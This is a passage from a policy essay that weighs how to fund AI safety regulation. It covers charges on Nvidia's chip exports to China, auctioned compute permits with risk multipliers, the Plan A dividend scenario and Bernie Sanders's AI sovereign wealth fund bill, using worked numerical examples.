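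Formally, the government has the two separate instruments that Tinbergen's rule calls for. The president can change the duty without changing the security conditions, and the bureau can change the conditions without changing the duty. But the location of the test links them. The bureau stresses that the laboratory must be impartial and expert, but an American laboratory could presumably meet both requirements in Taiwan. Officials can supervise a test more easily in the United States. But if they decided that testing the chips in Taiwan and shipping them from there was just as secure, and allowed it, the revenue would end.

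### What the arrangements raised

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. Those orders were worth $54 billion, and a 25 percent duty on them would have raised $13.5 billion.

Nvidia had still earned nothing from the programme when it published its quarterly report in May 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The main obstacle was now the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Deliveries began in August under Chinese import licences, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China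 under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in.

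| | H20, from August 2025 | H200, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 15 percent of sales revenue | 25 percent of the chip's import value |
| Legal form | Agreement with the companies, with no published regulation | Import duty, combined with a licensing rule |
| Nvidia's licensed sales | About $60 million | Up to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 |
| Payment implied by those sales | About $9 million | Up to $600 million |

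The duty from those sales was at most $600 million. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that the $2.4 billion covers Nvidia's whole Hopper family of chips, not just the H200, and customs may value a chip below its final price. The stock in Hong Kong makes the total harder to estimate. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys only about 89,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 cannot have been part of that quarter's sales. If all 600,000 had already passed through American customs, the duty could have reached about $4 billion. Even that would be far below $13.5 billion, because the revenue depended on a foreign government that had its own reasons to refuse.

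### Whether the government may charge for an export licence

The American Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court applied the ban to a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value. The government called it a fee for using the ports, but the court held that it was a tax on exports, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much port service it needs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids officials to charge a fee for processing or considering export licence applications.

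The 15 percent arrangement is hard to reconcile with either law. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that a share of sales revenue was plainly a tax, whatever officials called it, and that he did not expect the deal to last. The government could argue that the constitutional ban does not cover H20s shipped straight from Taiwan to China, because they never left an American state. It could also argue that it was charging for the right to sell, not for considering the application, though a court might not accept the distinction. In August 2025 the White House press secretary said only that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality.

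The 25 percent duty is a much more careful approach because it taxes imports, which the Constitution allows. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Nvidia owes the duty for importing chips rather than for applying to export them.

The exemptions are what leave the duty open to legal challenge. Trump justified the duty by America's dependence on foreign chips, but he exempted most foreign chips that stay in the country. The duty therefore falls, in the words of White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, on chips "not intended for use in the United States". In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court allowed general taxes on goods that later go abroad, but not taxes that apply because the goods are going abroad. A challenger could argue that this duty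 applies because the chips are going abroad. Nvidia has the clearest grounds to sue, but it would be suing the government that decides on its next licence.

### The objection to selling a security permission

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, described the 2025 deal as one of the "creative taxation schemes disguised as national security policy". His complaint can be set out as three premises. Payment does not make a dangerous sale safe, because a chip can train a weapons model just as well after the seller has paid. Officials have no security reason to charge for a safe sale. And a government that earns money from approvals has a reason to approve.

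#### Dangerous sales

Risk is a matter of degree, but the argument allows only for sales that are dangerous or safe. Suppose that selling a chip earns an American company $20,000 in profit and does $5,000 of expected harm to American security. A ban would give up a net gain of $15,000, while a corrective charge of $5,000 would allow the sale and compensate the public. Permission in return for payment can therefore make sense for moderate risks, but not where the harm is irreparable.

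Compensation also depends on where the money goes. Scissors said that risking security for revenue effectively amounted to cutting the defence budget. By that logic, the government could offset some of the risk by spending the revenue on countermeasures, such as better protection against Chinese hackers. But it had no plan for the 15 percent, and customs duties normally go into the general budget, so no security agency automatically receives more money when H200 sales rise.

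A charge can also deter barely profitable sales, but this one would have deterred few. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was 74.9 percent in early 2026. If the H200 had the same margin, a $27,000 chip would cost about $6,800 to make, and Nvidia would keep about $13,500 after production costs and the duty. The earlier 15 percent charge was milder. Bernstein analysts, quoted in International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*, expected it to reduce margins on the chips by 5 to 15 percentage points.

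If Nvidia passed the charge on to its customers, it could deter low-risk buyers while dangerous ones kept buying. Suppose an online shop would gain $5,000 from each chip and cause $500 of expected harm, and a disguised weapons laboratory would gain $50,000 and cause $100,000 of harm. If the price rose by $6,750, the shop would stop buying but the laboratory would not, so only the checks on buyers could stop the laboratory.

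#### Safe sales

Taxing only the sales that need security clearance makes most sense if those sales carry extra risk. A government can tax a safe sale simply to raise revenue, and it may have a special reason to tax chip sales to China, because export limits make chips scarce there and can give the seller an unearned profit. But Nvidia also makes large profits on chips it ships from Taiwan to Germany, and the United States charges no duty on those chips.

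The administration argued that the sales would benefit the United States. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that American chips discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from catching up. If Kessler and Sacks are right, each sale makes the United States more secure, and a 25 percent charge discourages sales the government should encourage. The charge is far too weak, however, if critics such as Saif Khan, a former White House official, are right. Khan calculated that the rule would let China buy about two million such chips, which would provide as much computing power as a typical American frontier developer owned.

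#### A reason to approve

The possible $13.5 billion was about a quarter of 1 percent of annual federal revenue, too little to drive national policy but enough for a president to promote as an achievement. Trump listed a benefit to taxpayers among his reasons, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the 15 percent deal as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

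None of this shows that money decided the outcome. Huang had lobbied for months, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the government also kept its ban on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. It did so even though a duty on those chips could have raised much more.

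On November 16 the bureau issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that this could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of revenue next year. But the rule is weaker evidence of independence than the ban on advanced chips, because the 25 percent duty did not apply to chips shipped directly to those data centres.

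The payments still harmed the licensing system by making its decisions harder to trust. When officials approve a sale and collect a quarter of its value, neither Congress nor an allied government can easily tell whether the officials thought the sale was safe.

### A frontier-model licence priced as a share of sales

If Congress required a licence for each frontier model and charged 15 percent of the model's sales, a model sold as an office assistant with $20 billion in annual sales would bring the government $3 billion a year. The price, like a levy on revenue, would depend on the model's popularity rather than its risk.

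Safety conditions would cost the government money. A filter that blocked risky requests and reduced the assistant's sales by 5 percent would cost the government $150 million a year. Another 90 days of testing before release would cost it about $740 million. Even if the licensing agency had a fixed budget, the politicians who appoint its head would notice the lost revenue.

The danger would be greatest if officials could negotiate the rate, as Trump did with Huang. A further test lasting 60 days would delay about $3.3 billion of the assistant's sales. To avoid the test, the developer might offer to pay 18 percent instead of 15, which would give the government an extra $600 million a year. The developer and the government would both gain, while the public would bear the risk of any problems the test would have found.

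Congress could prevent such bargains by fixing the rate in the statute and forbidding the licensing agency to discuss it. It could also require the agency to publish its safety reasons for every decision. But the payment would then be an ordinary levy on AI sales, which Congress could impose just as well without attaching it to a licence. A charge for the risk that remains after a model passes its tests would fit better in a licence, but it would have to depend on the test results instead of sales.

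A new statute could override the ban on fees for export licences, but not the constitutional ban on export taxes. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 by treating foreigners' access to the model as an export. If that access is an export, a developer could argue that a charge on its foreign sales is an export tax. The government might reply that the constitutional ban covers only goods and that access to a model is a service, but it would then have to explain why it treated the same access as an export for licensing. If half of the assistant's sales were abroad, $1.5 billion a year would depend on how this dispute was resolved.

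## Auctioned compute permits: one instrument for both goals

Trump and Huang negotiated the 15 percent charge on chip sales. An auction would remove the need to negotiate. A safety regulator would cap the computing power, or compute, that developers could use for high-stakes training, and developers would bid for permits to use shares of it. The number of permits would determine both how much training took place and how much money the government received.

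Suppose the regulator offers 20 permits, each covering 10^26 operations. Developers bid for as many as they want, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. If that bid is $80 million, the government collects $1.6 billion. A developer that later cancels a training run can sell its permits to a rival, but the total stays at 2 × 10^27 operations.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

An ordinary auction gives permits to the developers that pay most, which may not be the safest ones. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes requiring fewer permits from safer developers. A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and cap the compute available for them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of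 misuse. Their findings would set a multiplier that determines how many permits the developer needs for a given amount of compute.

For example, a developer with a multiplier of 1 would need five permits for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, while one with a multiplier of 0.4 would need two. At $80 million per permit, the safer developer would pay $240 million less. The first developer would therefore have reason to spend up to that amount to earn the lower multiplier.

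Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme. Christoph expects inspectors to make cheating cost more than complying, not to watch every run. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of catching an undeclared run that needed an $80 million permit, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million.

The auction money would pay for auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. Countries could also recognise one another's audits, so developers wouldn't have to repeat them in every market.

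Christoph's main argument for regulating compute is that officials can count it. Cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour, whereas judging what a model can do involves opinion. But the multipliers depend on that kind of judgement. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and wants permits to be used alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

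### How many permits to sell

Suppose developers will buy q permits when the price is 100 − q million dollars per permit. Revenue is the price times the quantity, or 100q − q² million dollars.

| Permits sold | Price ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 65 | 35 | 2,275 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 35 | 65 | 2,275 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |

If the government starts with a loose cap of 80 permits, tightening it to 50 makes training safer and raises another $900 million, so a finance minister would support the safety regulator up to that point. But if safety requires a cap of 20, going from 50 to 20 loses that $900 million. In general, a tighter cap raises more money as long as a 1 percent cut in permits increases the price by more than 1 percent.

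Permits are worth nothing without a cap, so almost any cap that restricts developers raises money. The revenue could help a safety law pass. Congress has put spectrum auctions into a budget act, and a permit auction passed the same way might need only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents would object that the revenue was incidental to the safety policy, and Senate rules don't allow such provisions in these bills.

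The conflict would worsen as AI became more valuable. If demand rose to price = 200 − quantity, 20 permits would bring in $3.6 billion, but revenue would peak at $10 billion with 100 permits. Keeping the strict cap would then mean giving up $6.4 billion a year instead of $900 million. As with the chip licences, the government would have a financial reason to sell more permits than was safe.

A government can resolve the conflict by adding another instrument, as Tinbergen's rule requires. If it wants only $1 billion, it can sell five-eighths of the 20 permits and give the rest away. If it wants $2.5 billion, it can still sell only 20 permits and raise the other $900 million through a levy on AI sales. In both cases the regulator sets the number of permits on safety grounds alone. But free permits would be a valuable gift to the developers who received them, so it would usually be better to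 sell all 20 and return any surplus revenue to the public.

### What the risk weights add

The regulator can also set Christoph's multipliers separately. Suppose it keeps the cap at 20 permits but offers a multiplier of 0.4 to developers that adopt safeguards that cost $10 million per 10^26 operations and remove 60 percent of the risk. If every developer adopts them, the 20 permits cover 50 units of training instead of 20, with the same total risk.

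Developers value the 50th unit at $50 million, so after paying for safeguards they would spend up to $40 million on permits for it. Each permit now covers two and a half units, so it sells for $100 million and the auction raises $2 billion. The government gets the same safety as before, $400 million more revenue and much more useful AI. It could not have achieved this by changing the number of permits alone.

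The gain disappears if the evaluators are wrong. If developers have learned to pass the tests but the safeguards remove no risk, the 50 units carry two and a half times the risk the regulator intended. Christoph compares the multipliers with banking rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Banking regulators made a similar mistake before 2008, when their rules treated highly rated mortgage securities as nearly safe and banks bought large amounts of securities that later collapsed in value.

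The multiplier should also reflect only risk. A finance ministry that wanted more revenue could press for generous discounts as easily as for a looser cap, and the public would find the discounts harder to notice. A careful government would therefore use both the cap and the multiplier for safety, and would need another way to control how much money it raised.

### Plan A and the citizens' dividend

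*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, describes a much larger permit system. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI, published it in July 2026. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Plan A's permits cover building computing hardware and robots, whereas Christoph's cover training runs. In the Plan A passage that Growiec and colleagues quote, permits are "sold to the highest bidder" and freely traded afterwards. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the countries let production grow no more than fourfold a year. It gives the 2032 American cap as 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and the price of a permit for one robot as about $200,000.

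Most of the money goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 a year each in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. With about 270 million adults in the United States, the dividend would cost about $12 trillion. That is consistent with the permit revenue, since the government would collect $16 trillion if it sold permits for all 80 million robots in one year, before selling any for compute. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, instead puts the dividend at $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. All these figures assume economic growth far beyond anything in history.

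In economic terms, Growiec and colleagues regard the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Ownership of the robots and chips would stay concentrated, but the public would share the proceeds. They expect such permits to keep reducing income inequality even when AI does all the work, but they do not expect this of a token tax. The charge would also be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because a company would have to buy the permit before building anything.

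#### Voters with a stake in the cap

The dividend would give every voter a financial interest in where the cap is set. On the invented demand curve, selling 20 permits would fund a yearly dividend of $45,000 per adult, and selling 50 would raise it to about $70,000. A politician who promised to raise the cap from 20 permits to 50 would be promising each adult about $25,000 more a year.

But without a cap there would be no permit revenue and no dividend. Voters might therefore want a looser cap but still punish anyone who tried to abolish it. The LessWrong review argues that the dividend would make the cap more politically stable than a near-total pause on AI, which would leave people poorer. This is an advantage of tying the goals together, because more people would support a safety rule if it paid them $45,000 a year.

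The agreement with China would also prevent Congress from selling more permits, although both governments could decide they wanted the money. The caps would be hard to agree on. The review sees no obvious way to divide them, since an equal limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had. It also sees some risk that the robot cap would divide the American parties, with Democrats demanding a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. *Plan A* itself puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

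Even this scenario, the most ambitious permit plan, relies mostly on separate instruments to keep models safe. Developers may train advanced models only in data centres that both countries monitor, and the two governments jointly raise a ceiling on the models' capabilities. The cap on robots and hardware mainly slows economic upheaval and makes it harder for either country to race ahead if the agreement fails. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and dealing with them a year or two later.

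### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

Instead of capping compute, a regulator could charge a fixed price for each unit and let developers decide how much to use. If the regulator knew their demand exactly, both methods would give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better when the regulator is uncertain about demand.

The answer depends on two slopes. Let b be how fast the harm from an extra unit rises as developers use more compute, and c how fast the value of an extra unit falls. Let σ² be the variance of unexpected shifts in demand. The expected advantage of a fixed price over a cap is

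Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

The fixed price is better if harm rises more slowly than value falls (b is smaller than c), and the cap is better if harm rises faster.

In the example, c is 1. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 10 higher or 10 lower than expected, so σ² is 100. A cap of 20 holds training at 20 units either way. A fixed price of $80 million leads to 30 units when demand is high and 10 when it is low. If b is 0.5, Δ is 25, so the fixed price is worth $25 million more than the cap, because it lets developers train more when training is unusually valuable and the extra harm is modest. If b is 4, Δ is −150, so the cap is worth $150 million more.

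A steep rise in harm past a threshold strengthens the case for a cap. Suppose 25 units are tolerable but any more would cause a $50 billion catastrophe. Under the fixed price, the catastrophe would happen half the time, an expected loss of $25 billion, while a cap of 20 would prevent it. But the regulator has to know roughly where the threshold is. If it set the cap at 30, developers would use all 30 units even when demand was low, and the catastrophe would happen every time.

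Weitzman's analysis also assumes that harm depends on the total quantity. That assumption suits carbon dioxide, because a tonne causes the same warming whichever factory emits it, but it suits AI less well. Twenty runs of 10^26 operations might all be harmless, while a single run of 2 × 10^27 produced a dangerous model. A developer could buy the permits for all twenty runs and use them on that single run without breaking the cap. The regulator would therefore need to limit the size of each run, or use multipliers that rose steeply with size. It should also be wary of letting developers save permits from year to year, since a developer that saved enough could carry out an enormous run.

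### Too many permits in Europe

The EU's carbon market shows how a quantity limit can fail. Governments gave away almost all the permits for 2005 to 2007, basing the allocations on poor data about past emissions and companies' own forecasts. In April 2006, the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted about 4 percent less than their permits allowed. The permit price roughly halved within days. Companies could not carry these permits over into 2008, and by late 2007 the permits were almost worthless.

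A new surplus built up after the 2008 recession and reached about 2 billion permits by 2013, enough to cover roughly a year of emissions. The EU then tightened the cap and, from 2019, moved surplus permits into a reserve. Emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47 percent since it began, according to Christoph, although the recession and subsidies for renewable energy account for part of the fall.

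When a regulator issues too many permits, both safety and revenue suffer. If it sold 80 permits expecting demand of 100 − q, but demand turned out to be 85 − q, the price would drop from $20 million to $5 million and revenue from $1.6 billion to $400 million. Developers could also train nearly as much as they liked. A minimum price, which California's carbon auctions have, would help both safety and revenue. At a minimum of $40 million, developers would buy only 45 permits and pay $1.8 billion.

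European officials could also correct their mistake later, since deeper cuts in one year make up for excess emissions in another. An AI regulator may not be able to, because a model trained under a loose cap still exists after the cap tightens, and nobody can withdraw it if someone has stolen or published its weights.

### How long compute remains a useful measure

A cap on compute works only if compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations. If Christoph's regulator had used that figure to define a high-stakes run, those models, including some that advanced the frontier, would have needed no permit.

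*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The table applies that rate to a regulator that keeps selling 20 permits, assuming that developers' demand for capability stays the same. Compute is measured by what it could have achieved at the start.

| Months | Units of compute, by starting standards | Price per permit ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) | Permits that would keep the original level of safety |
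|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 120 | 2,400 | 10 |
| 16 | 80 | 80 | 1,600 | 5 |
| 24 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

After eight months, a developer can do with one permit what took two at the start. The cap is now half as strict, but revenue has risen by $800 million, so the finance ministry has a financial incentive not to tighten it. After two years, developers have more permits than they can use and the price falls to zero, as it did in Europe's carbon market in 2007. If demand kept growing, the price would hold up for longer, but the loss of safety would be the same.

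The regulator could avoid this by cutting the number of permits in line with the last column. Revenue would then stay at $1.6 billion, because each permit would be worth more. But the regulator would have to halve the cap every eight months, relying on an uncertain estimate, while every developer opposed the cuts.

Permits would also speed up the decline in the compute needed to train a given model. A developer that had to pay $80 million per unit of compute would work harder on algorithms that needed less of it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit market to encourage this efficiency, because they want AI to use less energy and be affordable for academics and smaller companies. Greater efficiency serves those aims but weakens a safety cap, because a method that saves one developer compute can spread to others and make dangerous models cheaper to train.

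#### Hidden training runs

For now, a large training run is hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, because most are in huge data centres and sales records would reveal many of the rest. Training on scattered machines is also far behind, with the largest such run so far reaching only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training one frontier model this way would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers.

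If the compute required kept halving every eight months, that share would fall to about 1 percent after two years and 0.1 percent after four. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. A permit system could therefore provide extra time, perhaps a decade or more with strict controls, but it could not be permanent.

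#### Thresholds in other laws

Every legal threshold based on compute has this weakness, including the 10^26 operations in California's and New York's laws and the FRONTIER Act. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could match a model that needed 10^26 operations with only 10^25 a little over two years later. If legislators lowered the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, they would therefore have to lower it again after about that long. Each reduction would also cover more weak models from developers with inefficient methods, including universities and small companies.

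Regulators could instead use the executive order's test of hacking ability or Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, but neither provides units of risk that they could sell as permits.

A rough measure is a much smaller problem for a levy than for a safety rule. If a levy on compute misses one efficient developer, the government loses some money and can correct the rate in the next budget, but the harm from a dangerous model that a safety cap misses may be irreversible. A regulator that relied on permits for both goals would have to keep redefining the unit for safety reasons, and each change would alter what developers owed.

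## Public shareholding: the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would make the public the owner of half of every large AI company, whereas a permit auction takes money from developers without giving the government a stake in them. The shares would bring in income, and their votes would give the public a say over dangerous projects. Sanders (2026) gave both reasons in a Senate speech on June 1, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Asked about the income in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he called the votes "the more important point".

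### A tax paid in new shares

The bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued shares, on any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million of annual receipts from AI. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep their shares but own only half of the company. If the company was worth $100 billion, their combined stake would fall to $50 billion.

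The design comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They argue that a tax paid in shares reaches companies that make no profit yet, compensates the public for writing and data that developers used without permission, and gives displaced workers part of the profits from the technology that replaced them. They expect some loss of investment, want the tax to work alongside regulation, and do not envision the government taking a controlling stake.

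The bill goes well beyond frontier developers. It covers companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved. It also covers AI data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robots. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that this scope includes Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft.

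Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. Axios doubts that a large technology company can tell the two apart. Google, for example, would have to decide whether a search engine that answers questions with an AI model is an AI business.

A less noticed rule would require a covered company to give the fund an equal number of shares whenever it issued shares to investors or staff. If the $100 billion company, now half owned by the fund, raised $10 billion from new investors, the fund's stake would grow from $50 billion to $55 billion and the original owners' stake would shrink from $50 billion to $45 billion. The initial tax would fall on investments already made, but this rule would make each new investment more expensive, and frontier developers need a great deal of new investment.

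### The commission

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would choose four members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. One seat would be for public safety or national security, and others would be for labour, privacy, fund management and AI experience.

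The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals. In Tinbergen's terms, the commission would have five targets at each company and one instrument, its block of votes.

It would also put its representatives on company boards. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, so a director who voted for an expensive safety measure could face a lawsuit. The bill would let the public's directors pursue the five goals even at the shareholders' expense and protect them from such lawsuits.

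### Where the $1,000 would come from

Each year Congress could appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year. The bill allows this money to go to payments to people or to health care, education or housing. If all of it were shared equally among about 340 million people, each would receive roughly $1,030.

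If a half stake in the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced plans to go public at about a trillion dollars. A half stake in those two would supply only $1 trillion, so most of the fund would have to come from other businesses, such as chipmakers and data-centre owners.

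The estimate also uses current share prices, but investors might pay less for the companies once the government held half the votes. If share prices fell by 30 percent, the payment would fall to about $720.

Cash is a bigger problem. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the same dividend on each share. That is 5 percent of the companies' value, while large American companies typically pay 1 or 2 percent. If the AI companies paid 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

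The commission might sell shares to make up the difference. Roll Call reports that the bill forbids this, but the text says only that no payout "shall require" a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to choose one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence. This seems unlikely, because the fund would lose a vote with each share it sold. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 47.5 percent after one year and to about 30 percent after ten.

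Sanders replied to doubts about profits by saying that Americans could not lose money on shares they got for free (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). Families could still come to rely on a payment that later shrank. According to the bill's findings, Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

### Would the commission delay a release?

Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for three more months. Waiting would reduce the company's value by $2 billion, while releasing it now would do $3 billion of expected harm to the public. If private shareholders owned the whole company, they would bear the full $2 billion loss from waiting but little of the harm from release, so they would release the model. If the fund owned half the shares, it would lose $1 billion by waiting, and the public would avoid $3 billion of harm. A commission that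 counted both would vote to wait, but one that cared only about the payout would vote with the private shareholders to release the model.

A single delay would reduce the payout so little that commissioners could easily ignore it. A loss of $1 billion to the fund would cut the annual payment by $50 million, or about 15 cents per person. But if stricter safety rules lowered the value of the whole industry by 30 percent, each person would lose about $310 a year, which the politicians who appoint the commissioners would find much harder to ignore.

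The 50 percent rate also sets both the public's income and its votes. Congress could not lower the rate to collect less money without reducing the public's control as well.

### Half the votes is not a majority

The fund would hold exactly half the votes, and a motion usually needs more than half. It would receive the same mix of share types as the existing owners, so a founder who had 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30. At a company with many small shareholders, some of them don't vote, so the fund would normally win. If the holders of four-fifths of the private shares voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes. If the private owners all voted against it, the vote would be tied.

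A tie blocks only decisions that need a vote. Shareholders vote on directors and mergers, but executives usually decide when to release a model. If five public and five private directors split over whether to order a delay, the motion would fail and the release would go ahead. The same tie would stop the release if the company's rules required the board to approve it. The bill doesn't require this, so Sanders's promise that the public's representatives could tell billionaires "sorry, you can't do that" would depend on each company's procedures. Congress could fix this by requiring board approval for the release of every frontier model.

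### What an owner can see and do

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that owners have direct access to information and can act before harm occurs, while regulators tend to react afterwards. Owners do have an advantage over outside researchers, because a director might learn that a model had failed a safety test months before anyone outside the company did.

But a director can't fine the company, search its offices or set rules for its competitors. Directors also learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they are supposed to check. The bill caps the commission's staff salaries at a federal grade worth less than $200,000 a year, so it might struggle to hire people who could judge a developer's tests. The commission would also have no votes in a laboratory with less than $200 million in sales, even if the laboratory had a dangerous model.

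Ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the government cannot stay neutral towards companies it owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). If a regulator fined a covered company $1 billion, half the loss would fall on the public's fund.

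### Owning all the competitors

A shareholder in every developer has less reason to want any of them to race than a shareholder in only one. Suppose the fund owns half of Developer A and half of Developer B. A delays a model for safety tests and loses $10 billion in value, $8 billion of which goes to B as customers switch. A's private owners lose $5 billion. The fund also loses $5 billion on A but gains $4 billion on B, so the delay costs it only $1 billion.

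Price competition is also unattractive to the fund, because a price cut at A mostly takes sales from B, which the fund also partly owns. The bill therefore forbids the commission to use its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. Developers compete partly on release dates, so voting for the same three-month test at both companies might break the rule. The commission could still vote for a delay at A alone, but A's private owners would probably resist because they would have no share in B's gain.

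Congress could exempt safety votes from the ban. It could also require every developer to run the same test, which would not depend on public shareholding. Neither the votes nor the fund's incentives would affect Chinese developers, because the fund would not hold their shares.

### Would a dividend build support for oversight?

Sharing AI's gains might make voters more willing to support public control of the industry. A yearly payment would remind them that they owned part of it, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so they could see how it used their shares. Jay Hammond, the governor who promoted Alaska's dividend, similarly wanted residents to have a personal reason to protect the state's oil fund from politicians, and the fund has lasted for 50 years. But in 2016 another governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme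 court upheld the veto because the dividend needed an annual appropriation, as Sanders's payment would.

Alaskans had a reason to defend their fund, but not necessarily to defend strict rules for oil companies. Under *Plan A*'s permit scheme, voters would lose the dividend if Congress abolished the cap. Under Sanders's bill, Congress could remove public safety from the commission's goals without reducing the dividend, which might even rise. The bill's dividend would therefore probably build more support for public ownership than for slowing AI down.

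An accident could change that. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, warns that voters may blame the government for harm caused by companies it partly owns. He thinks this could discourage politicians from taking the shares at all. If they did take the shares, the risk of blame would give the commission a reason to be careful.

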